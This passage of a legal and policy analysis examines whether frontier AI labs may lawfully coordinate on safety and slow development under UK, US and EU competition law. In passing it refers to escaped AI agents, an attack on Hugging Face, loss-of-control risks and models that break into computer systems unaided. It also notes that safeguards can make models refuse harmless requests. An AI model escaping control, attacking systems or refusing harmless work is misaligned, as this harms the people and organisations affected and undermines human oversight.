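OpenAI also says it can manage without a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would presumably benefit from a waiver too. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to be about safety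 cooperation rather than an agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane's remarks therefore support Kanter on levels A and B, but not on level C.

The critics' main precedent is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC accepted companies sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats. Woodward said the administration was considering updating it to cover AI. An update could reassure labs about incident reports, but the original did not address agreements about output or the pace of development.

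Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubts that AI labs need to coordinate. According to Clubic, a French technology site, he argues that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim was another company and OpenAI's customers might have lost nothing.

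### Whether uncertainty deters cooperation

Anthropic raised the problem well before Amodei's essay. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, quoted by Felstead, the company asked regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination existing law permits. In 2026 Amodei went further and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express quotes him.

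Felstead accepts much of Kanter's account of the law. He thinks sharing incident reports, testing one another's models and even building models together are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most of this work. But a lab must decide whether to cooperate before any court has ruled. It would bear the legal costs itself, while much of the safety benefit would go to the public and to its rivals. A small legal risk could therefore stop a useful project.

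An investigation would be expensive even if the lab had done nothing wrong. Clubic reports that one could last several years and require testimony from executives and millions of pages of documents. Investigators could also take the devices of several hundred employees to preserve evidence. Felstead points out that enforcers have limited resources and do not open a case merely because competitors are working together. But customers and competitors can also sue, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination to slow AI.

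US officials have added to the uncertainty. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In March, Omeed Assefi, then the acting antitrust chief, promised clearer guidance (Eichelberger, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, 2026). In April he said he wanted to make sure that AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026), which would have warned company lawyers without telling them where the limits were.

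It is still unclear how much useful work this uncertainty has prevented. No lab is known to have identified a warning it withheld or a test it abandoned on legal advice, and three of the largest labs were willing to hold talks and say so publicly. None of them had asked Woodward for a meeting, which also suggests that the problem was not urgent, though he was speaking only five days after Amodei's essay appeared. Labs may also have been reluctant to draw an enforcer's attention to their plans. Koenig reported in October that when AI companies did approach federal regulators, they asked for a broad exemption.

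### Guidance or an exemption

Kanter and Felstead both think most safety cooperation is lawful. They differ mainly on whether labs need more certainty about it. Guidance could provide some of that certainty without changing the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the competition experts consulted in November opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, including prompt replies to companies that ask about a specific plan.

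The experts gave several reasons for opposing an exemption:

- Industries have a long history of setting anti-competitive standards and justifying them as safety measures.
- Congress might write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, and guidance is easier to change.
- If the law accepted safety as a justification for restricting competition, other industries could ask for the same treatment for other social goals.

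The third objection, one expert's concern about competition agencies weighing benefits outside their expertise, applies less to the UK. Under paragraph 7, a minister makes that judgement, and Parliament has already provided that public policy can justify an exclusion. The second objection is weaker too, because a minister can let an exclusion order expire or replace it without an Act of Parliament. But this flexibility also makes lobbying easier, since the labs would have to persuade one minister rather than a legislature.

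Like the CMA's pandemic guidance, guidance for AI companies would not prevent private lawsuits, although Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive. An agency also cannot create a statutory exemption by issuing a policy statement. Guidance could therefore make levels A and B safer but could not make an unlawful pacing agreement lawful.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Banks and Schiff's proposal belongs at level A, so it would not permit a slowdown even if it became law. Congress is not known to have passed it, and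 no new US guidance on AI safety cooperation is known to have appeared by the end of November 2026.

### How the answer changes in the UK

Under section 9 of the Competition Act, an agreement is exempt if it contributes to production, distribution or progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Many agreements at levels A and B could meet these conditions, and informal CMA guidance, like that it already offers on environmental agreements, could reassure the labs. Level C agreements would find the conditions hardest to meet because they would delay products that consumers want and, if all the leading labs joined, could remove most of the competition to develop better models.

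At level A, a minister could reasonably ask the labs to approach the CMA first. If the CMA gave a clear and favourable answer, the labs would have little need for an order. If it declined to answer, or answered too late for a warning to be useful, they would have evidence of a real obstacle.

The labs would still need to be careful about how they shared information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in February the CMA opened an investigation into suspected information-sharing among major hotel chains through a company that provides them with data services. This suggests that passing information through an outside body is not a sufficient safeguard, so labs would have to control what that body passed on to their competitors. However, the investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and hotel data is very different from a report about escaped AI agents. The CMA has made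 no known statement on safety cooperation between frontier labs.

### The charge that protection would entrench the largest labs

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objects to companies asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

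To illustrate his concern, suppose a new law requires every developer to pass tests that cost £20 million. A large lab can afthis, but a start-up may not be able to. If the established labs also have permission to agree among themselves, they can compete less with one another while the law keeps the start-up out. Either measure alone might be tolerable because it would leave one source of competition in place.

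Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more concerned about who writes the rules. He called Amodei's proposal the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation, and objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" protected by a waiver. Cohere competes with the labs, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he is also well placed to know how a larger competitor's rules would affect a smaller company.

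Others reject the labs' stated motives. According to Clubic, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse".

Two Republican senators were equally hostile. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, quotes Josh Hawley refusing to give "a small group of three or four" of the most powerful companies in history exemptions that would let them collude. Ted Cruz accused AI chief executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and suggested that if they were about to destroy the world, they should simply stop.

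Hawley has proposed an alternative. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wants companies to be liable for harm caused by AI agents they designed recklessly, and users to be liable if they deploy agents recklessly. This would give each lab a reason to be careful without any agreement between competitors. However, a court can award damages only after harm occurs, and a company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe.

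Roger Alford, a law professor and former second in command of the Antitrust Division, offers a more sympathetic explanation for the labs' request. He says they want an exemption because they don't want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed. But the effect of an agreement does not depend on motive, and a lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe could still support a test that happened to exclude its competitors.

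The charge that coordination would entrench the leading labs fits some levels of coordination better than others. Sharing incident reports would do little to protect those labs if smaller developers could also receive the reports. Common tests are a greater concern because they can raise the cost of entering the market. A voluntary pause could help outsiders, since a company like Cohere could continue training while the leaders waited.

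That advantage would disappear if the government made the pause compulsory for everyone, or if customers would buy from outsiders only after they passed the members' tests. The leaders would also save money during a pause, because they could keep selling their existing models with less pressure to replace them. Ferguson's objection is therefore strongest when an exclusion order is combined with other measures, and a minister making an order would need to consider what AI legislation the government planned to introduce alongside it.

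### The reply that safety can protect competition

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argued in a LinkedIn post reported by Clubic that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. An accident could destroy businesses, frighten customers away or lead governments to shut down development. An agreement that prevented one could leave customers with more AI products in the long run, even if some arrived later.

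He also relies on the US doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets companies accept a restriction on competition if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, two labs jointly testing a model might support the testing by agreeing not to release the model until the tests had finished.

A pacing agreement is harder to defend in this way because delay is its main purpose. John Bergmayer, of the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs have damaged their own case by talking about slowing down. He says they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement if a US court decided its sole purpose was to restrict output.

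Bergmayer's advice is best read as covering what the labs agree to do as well as how they describe it. If they really organised their cooperation around testing, each lab could resume work once its own model had passed. But if they chose a delay first and added the tests to justify it, a court could disregard the wording.

Lawrence's argument about output also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the agreement would reduce that likelihood. Suppose a pause delays all new models by three months, and a serious accident would stop development for two years. The pause preserves output on average only if it reduces the chance of the accident by at least 12.5 percentage points, because three months is one-eighth of two years. If the accident would stop development for ten years, a reduction of 2.5 points would be enough. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can currently estimate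 the real ones with confidence.

Paragraph 7 is not limited to economic benefits, so a UK minister would not have to win this argument about output. Lawrence's reasoning would still help, because it shows that a pause may harm customers less than it first appears.

### What the CMA found about links between AI companies

The strength of the entrenchment objection depends partly on how competitive the market already is, and US officials have disagreed about this. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, saw no concentration problem. He counted at least five frontier labs and said their models overtook one another every week. But Slater, who then headed the Antitrust Division, warned that AI could concentrate control over speech even more than today's digital platforms have, and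 argued that competition was the best way to counter the resulting risk of bias.

The CMA has examined the connections between AI labs as well as their number. In April 2024 it published an update on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many other AI products depend on. It identified more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It was concerned that companies with existing market power could use these links, or their control of computing power and other essential inputs, to protect themselves from competition.

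The CMA then considered whether several partnerships counted as mergers. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, in which it had invested. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI but had not taken control of it. These decisions settled only whether the CMA could investigate the partnerships under the merger rules, not whether the partnerships were good for competition.

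These findings give the entrenchment objection some support. Five labs are less independent than they look if some of them share investors or buy computing power from one another's owners. A start-up outside a safety scheme might have to rent computing power from a company linked to a member, and that company would have a reason to treat it badly. The Chapter II prohibition would protect the start-up only if the start-up could prove the supplier was dominant.

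The CMA made these findings before the incidents of 2026, while studying investments and access to inputs. It did not assess a coordinated slowdown, so the findings do not prove that a safety agreement would be a cartel. They also don't rebut Lawrence's argument, because a concentrated market could still suffer a catastrophe that an agreement would prevent. Concentration makes a pause more practical, since fewer labs have to agree, but also more harmful to customers, who have fewer alternatives while they wait.

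Before making an order, a minister could therefore ask the CMA to update its 2024 work. The update would be most useful if it showed which developers depend on the proposed members for computing power and whether they could switch suppliers. If many could not, the order should require members to keep supplying them on fair terms.

### When a safety standard becomes a limit on quality

An agreement can also harm the public by keeping safety standards low. Alford warns that labs that agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of quality-fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. The clearest example comes from the car industry.

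Diesel cars can reduce their nitrogen oxide emissions by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. They agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The European Commission found that these agreements removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

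In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, or about $1 billion. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or dividing up of customers, and the Commission reduced the fines partly because the case was the first of its kind. It accepted that some of the companies' cooperation was lawful, such as standardising the filler neck of the tank and discussing quality standards for AdBlue.

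In a similar later case about the recycling of old cars, the CMA fined ten car manufacturers and two trade bodies more than £77 million in April 2025. Among other things, manufacturers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the legal minimum. Customers who cared about the environment therefore had less information when choosing a car.

AI labs could make the same mistake with a common safety standard. Suppose they agree that every new model must resist 95 per cent of attempts to make it help with a cyberattack. If each lab can still reach 99 per cent and tell customers, the standard is a minimum, and the labs can compete on safety. If they also agree that nobody will go beyond 95 per cent, or that nobody will advertise a better result, the standard becomes a maximum. A lab with a better defence would then have less reason to use it.

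Labs might not see harm in agreeing to do no more than a safety standard requires. Extra safeguards cost money and can make a model refuse harmless requests, so each lab might welcome an assurance that its rivals would not exceed the standard. An engineer could give that assurance in a technical meeting without anyone mentioning prices. Labs should therefore control what their staff discuss in such meetings, even when everyone present works on safety.

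Felstead describes other ways in which a well-intentioned agreement could become a cartel. Two labs might fix prices by agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they could keep funding safety research. Or they might divide up the market, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work.

Like the AdBlue cartel, a pacing agreement limits technical development. It limits capability rather than safety, but capability is also a form of quality. The important difference is that the carmakers' agreement left the air dirtier than it could have been, while a successful pause would benefit the public by reducing a danger. If the labs only postponed their releases, customers would get worse products with no gain in safety.

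The illustrative order would not protect a maximum safety standard, because its list of permitted activities does not include one and it bans other restrictions of competition. A minister could make this clearer by stating that every threshold is a minimum and that any member may exceed it, publish its results and advertise them. The order could also require members to give the CMA the minutes of their technical meetings. This would be more useful than telling the CMA the agreement's general purpose, since the carmakers reached their understanding through technical details that sounded harmless.

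## What a UK order would leave exposed to other laws

An exclusion order changes only UK law. Most frontier AI labs are American and sell the same models worldwide, so a pacing agreement that was lawful in the UK could still be illegal in the United States and the EU. An order that lifted only the Chapter I prohibition would also leave several other UK laws in force, including a criminal offence that individuals can commit.

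### How US law treats a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without examining their effects on the market. These include price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, meaning agreements whose only purpose is to limit supply.

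The choice between the two approaches would probably decide the case. Holland & Knight thinks a court could classify a pacing agreement as an output restriction, because the labs would be limiting the quality or pace of what they produce. The firm cites two Supreme Court decisions that show a good motive might not help much.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), an engineers' professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In *FTC v Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though higher fees might have improved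 representation.

The labs could point out that both groups were protecting their own income, whereas a lab that pauses gives up the revenue from a better model. This is a real difference, but the engineers' case is still a serious problem for the labs because the Court rejected a safety argument without deciding whether it was true.

US penalties are also heavier than British ones. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and private claimants can recover three times their losses. Each company in an unlawful agreement is liable for the full damages and cannot make the others contribute. A small lab could therefore have to pay for losses suffered by its larger partners' customers.

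### Why UK permission would be no defence

The leading US case on conduct permitted by foreign law, *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), involved British companies. Nineteen US states and many private claimants accused American insurers and London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring to restrict the liability cover that American businesses could buy. The London companies had allegedly agreed, among other things, to exclude North American pollution risks from their cover. They replied that Parliament regulated their market and that British law allowed what they had done. The UK government supported them in the US Supreme Court.

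The Court let the claims against the reinsurers proceed by five votes to four. It held that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States and did have one. It found no conflict with British law that would justify dismissing the claims, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law forbade, and they could have obeyed both by not making the agreement.

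The same reasoning would apply to an exclusion order, which permits companies to cooperate but does not require them to. American labs would have a weaker case than the reinsurers did, since they would make most of their decisions and train most of their models in the United States.

The four dissenting judges would have given more weight to Britain's interest in regulating its own market. The Court later showed more concern for other countries' laws in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v Empagran* (2004), when it limited claims by buyers whose losses abroad from a worldwide vitamin cartel were independent of its effects in the United States. That decision might protect the labs from some claims by British customers in American courts, but not from claims by American customers.

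The result could be different if UK law required the slowdown. In 2021 a US federal appeals court ordered a claim against Chinese vitamin C exporters dismissed because it found that Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. A UK statute that imposed a slowdown would give labs a better argument than an exclusion order, at least for what they did in the UK. An American court would be much less likely to accept that argument for a training run in Texas.

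The UK also has a law for resisting foreign competition claims, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. It lets a minister forbid businesses in the UK to comply with certain foreign measures, and it bars UK courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages. These protections would do little for American labs, because claimants could collect from the labs' assets in the United States. The Act also lets some companies recover the excess damages they have paid, but not companies whose principal place of business is in the country where the court made the award.

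### The class action over the alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, American customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California over the idea of pacing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report, the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mainly through the public replies to Amodei on 12 September, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

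The complaint also relies on a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July. The signatories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to a fuller version of the same report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

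The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. US law generally protects such joint lobbying, even when the companies want a rule that would reduce competition.

The subscribers' hardest task is to prove an agreement existed. Under *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the claim as being about companies "publicly agreeing" to slow down, but the reported replies from Altman and Musk contained no promise to limit development. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which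 is difficult if the companies continued to release better models.

The known rulings so far are procedural, and none addresses whether the companies made an unlawful agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and rely on arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by 16 November the judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

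A UK order could make a later claim of this kind easier to prove. The minister's public register would give American claimants official evidence that the agreement existed, so they would no longer need to infer it from social media posts.

In November another group of claimants asked for the opposite result. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four non-profits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. A court is unlikely to grant such a broad order at an early stage. If it did, the order would require each company to stop, so the companies would not need to agree with one another.

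### What a US release would take

Encouragement from the US government would not be enough to protect the labs. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

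Congress could pass a new exemption for AI labs, but it would have to cover state competition laws as well as the Sherman Act. Otherwise, a state such as California could still sue under its own law.

The president could also use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. It allows the government to arrange "voluntary agreements" between companies and gives those companies a defence to antitrust claims. The table compares this power with the UK one.

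| | UK exclusion order | US voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | A Secretary of State | The president, or an official with delegated authority |
| Test | Exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy | Conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness for it |
| Role of competition officials | None required | The attorney general must find that no less anti-competitive arrangement would work |
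| Records of meetings | None required | A full transcript |
| Time limit | None required | Five years, with possible extensions |
| Effect | The Chapter I prohibition does not apply | Companies have a defence, but must prove that they followed the rules |

The defence covers civil and criminal cases, including those under similar state laws. It also protects companies while they develop an agreement under the official procedure, so labs could discuss a pause before the government approved one. This is close to what Amodei requested, because the government would run the discussions and provide the legal protection.

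The government used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. Like the UK's groceries order, that agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them. An agreement to slow AI development would be a much less natural use of a law about production.

Supporters could reply that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model able to break into computer systems without human help threatens that infrastructure. Opponents could argue that a slowdown would delay models the armed forces want. The argument for using the Act is reasonable for a short pause after a dangerous test result, but weak for a general limit on the pace of development. The US government is not known to have started the process for AI labs.

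### How EU law treats a pacing agreement

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's equivalent of the Chapter I prohibition. According to *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), it can apply to any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies, including the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project. They conclude that companies that design their cooperation carefully should avoid serious competition concerns. Companies can either make an agreement that does not restrict competition or meet the conditions for exemption in Article 101(3), which closely resemble those in section 9 of the UK Act.

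A 2008 case about Irish beef shows why this advice is much easier to follow for shared testing than for a pacing agreement. Ireland's main beef processors had planned to cut their total capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed in business compensating those that left. A government task force had recommended that the industry rationalise. The EU's Court of Justice still held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the companies also wanted to rescue a struggling industry. Labs that agreed to slow down with a government's encouragement would be in a similar position.

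EU courts have sometimes accepted a public interest justification. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the ban could reasonably be considered necessary for the proper practice of law. But in its 2023 judgment on the European Super League, a proposed football competition, the Court ruled that this reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object. A pacing agreement classed as a restriction by object would have to qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3), and its parties would struggle to show that it promoted technical progress and benefited consumers.

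The Commission has no general power like the one in paragraph 7. It can declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only if the agreement either does not restrict competition or meets the conditions for exemption. In 2020 it used a special power in EU farm law to let milk producers plan production together. It can also give companies informal guidance, as it did that year for makers of generic medicines.

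If EU legislation left the labs no choice but to slow down together, Article 101 would not apply. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to slow down together. Huijts points out that internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside the Act. A lab therefore could not claim that the Act had forced it to agree a joint pause in training.

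### What the UK–EU cooperation agreement changes

A new UK-EU agreement gives the CMA a formal way to work with the Commission and national competition authorities in the EU. The two sides signed it in February 2026, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 19 October, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026) reports that it was not yet in force on 9 November.

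The text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026), would not make the EU recognise a UK exclusion order. Article 12 provides that nothing in the agreement requires a change to existing domestic law. Its main provisions would affect a pacing agreement in three ways:

- If the Commission publicly opened an investigation that was likely to affect important UK interests, it would have to notify the CMA promptly.
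- The Commission would have to consider those interests and make reasonable efforts to accommodate them, as far as its own law and interests allowed.
- The CMA and the Commission could share information, but neither would have to.

The second provision would let the UK explain why it had allowed a pause. But the agreement does not define "important interests", and Mayer Brown notes that the authorities can still reach different conclusions. The UK also could not take a disagreement to the formal dispute procedure under its trade agreement with the EU.

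Labs would need to be careful about what they gave the CMA. The firm explains that the CMA generally needs written consent from the company that supplied confidential information before sharing it, but can sometimes disclose information without it when its own functions require this. The Commission could use shared information as evidence only in a competition case on the same subject. It could read the public part of the UK register without the CMA's help.

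The agreement places stricter limits on evidence against individuals. The Commission has no power to punish individuals under EU competition law, so the CMA could not use evidence from the Commission's investigation to put a lab executive in prison. It might be able to use that evidence to disqualify the executive as a company director, if the Commission had respected equivalent rights of defence when obtaining it.

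### What remains under UK law

An exclusion from Chapter I would affect only some of the UK competition laws listed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text. Abuse of dominance would remain unlawful unless the minister also lifted the Chapter II prohibition. The CMA could still open a market investigation, which allows it to impose remedies on an industry even if no company has broken the law.

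An order under paragraph 7 would also leave in place the cartel offence in section 188 of the Enterprise Act 2002, because that offence does not depend on a breach of the Chapter I prohibition. Executives could therefore still face prison. The offence applies to individuals who agree that competing businesses will fix prices, share out customers, rig bids, or limit supply or production in the UK. An agreement to withhold new models from British customers could meet that description.

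Under section 188A, the labs' executives do not commit the cartel offence if the arrangement provides for customers to receive certain information before they buy, or for the labs to publish that information in an official gazette before they carry out the arrangement. The information includes the labs' names, the products affected and enough detail to show why the offence might otherwise apply. It need not describe a model's weaknesses, so the labs could comply without revealing security secrets.

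An entry on the minister's register would probably not be enough, because the register is not one of the official gazettes and, under a 14-day notification rule, the entry could appear after a pause had begun. The labs should therefore publish their own notice before the pause starts. Section 188B also provides defences for people who did not intend to hide the arrangement from customers or from the CMA, and for those who took reasonable steps to get lawyers' advice on it beforehand.

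Prosecutions for the cartel offence have been rare, and the CMA would be unlikely to pursue executives for something a minister had deliberately allowed. But an executive deciding whether to sign would want firmer assurance than a prediction about the CMA's priorities.

Customers and competitors could still claim damages for anticompetitive conduct outside the order. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal, one representative can sue for a whole class of UK customers, except those who opt out. Hua and Belfield cite a claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. That case later settled for £200 million, so a company may pay far less than the amount claimed. Unlike American claimants, members of a UK class cannot recover three times their losses.

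### What a UK-only order could still achieve

An order could protect the labs from the CMA and from most UK competition claims over their cooperation in the UK. This would be most useful for UK-based work, such as joint testing in London with Google DeepMind and AISI. Information-sharing and common tests also carry less risk under US and EU law, so removing the UK risk could be enough to persuade cautious lawyers to approve them. For a pacing agreement, UK protection alone would make little difference, because the American claims could be much larger.

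Other governments could use the order as a model. Officials in Washington or Brussels would have a tested list of permitted activities, a notification system and some evidence of whether labs followed the conditions. Some countries already have a suitable power. Australia's competition regulator, for example, can authorise an agreement if its public benefits outweigh the harm, and did so for supermarkets in March 2020.

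A minister could also write the UK order so that it protected a joint pause only while the labs had a US release for the same conduct. This would avoid encouraging them to make an agreement that American customers could sue over. But the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments might object that this let a foreign government decide when the UK exclusion applied.

The government could also bring the labs together itself. Officials could set the agenda, invite smaller developers, keep minutes and stop discussions of prices or release dates. They could also invite American and European competition officials, which would make a later misunderstanding less likely but would not give the labs immunity. Meetings about incident reports and defences against cyberattacks could probably begin without an order. These meetings would also help the labs identify any useful cooperation that UK competition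 law was preventing.
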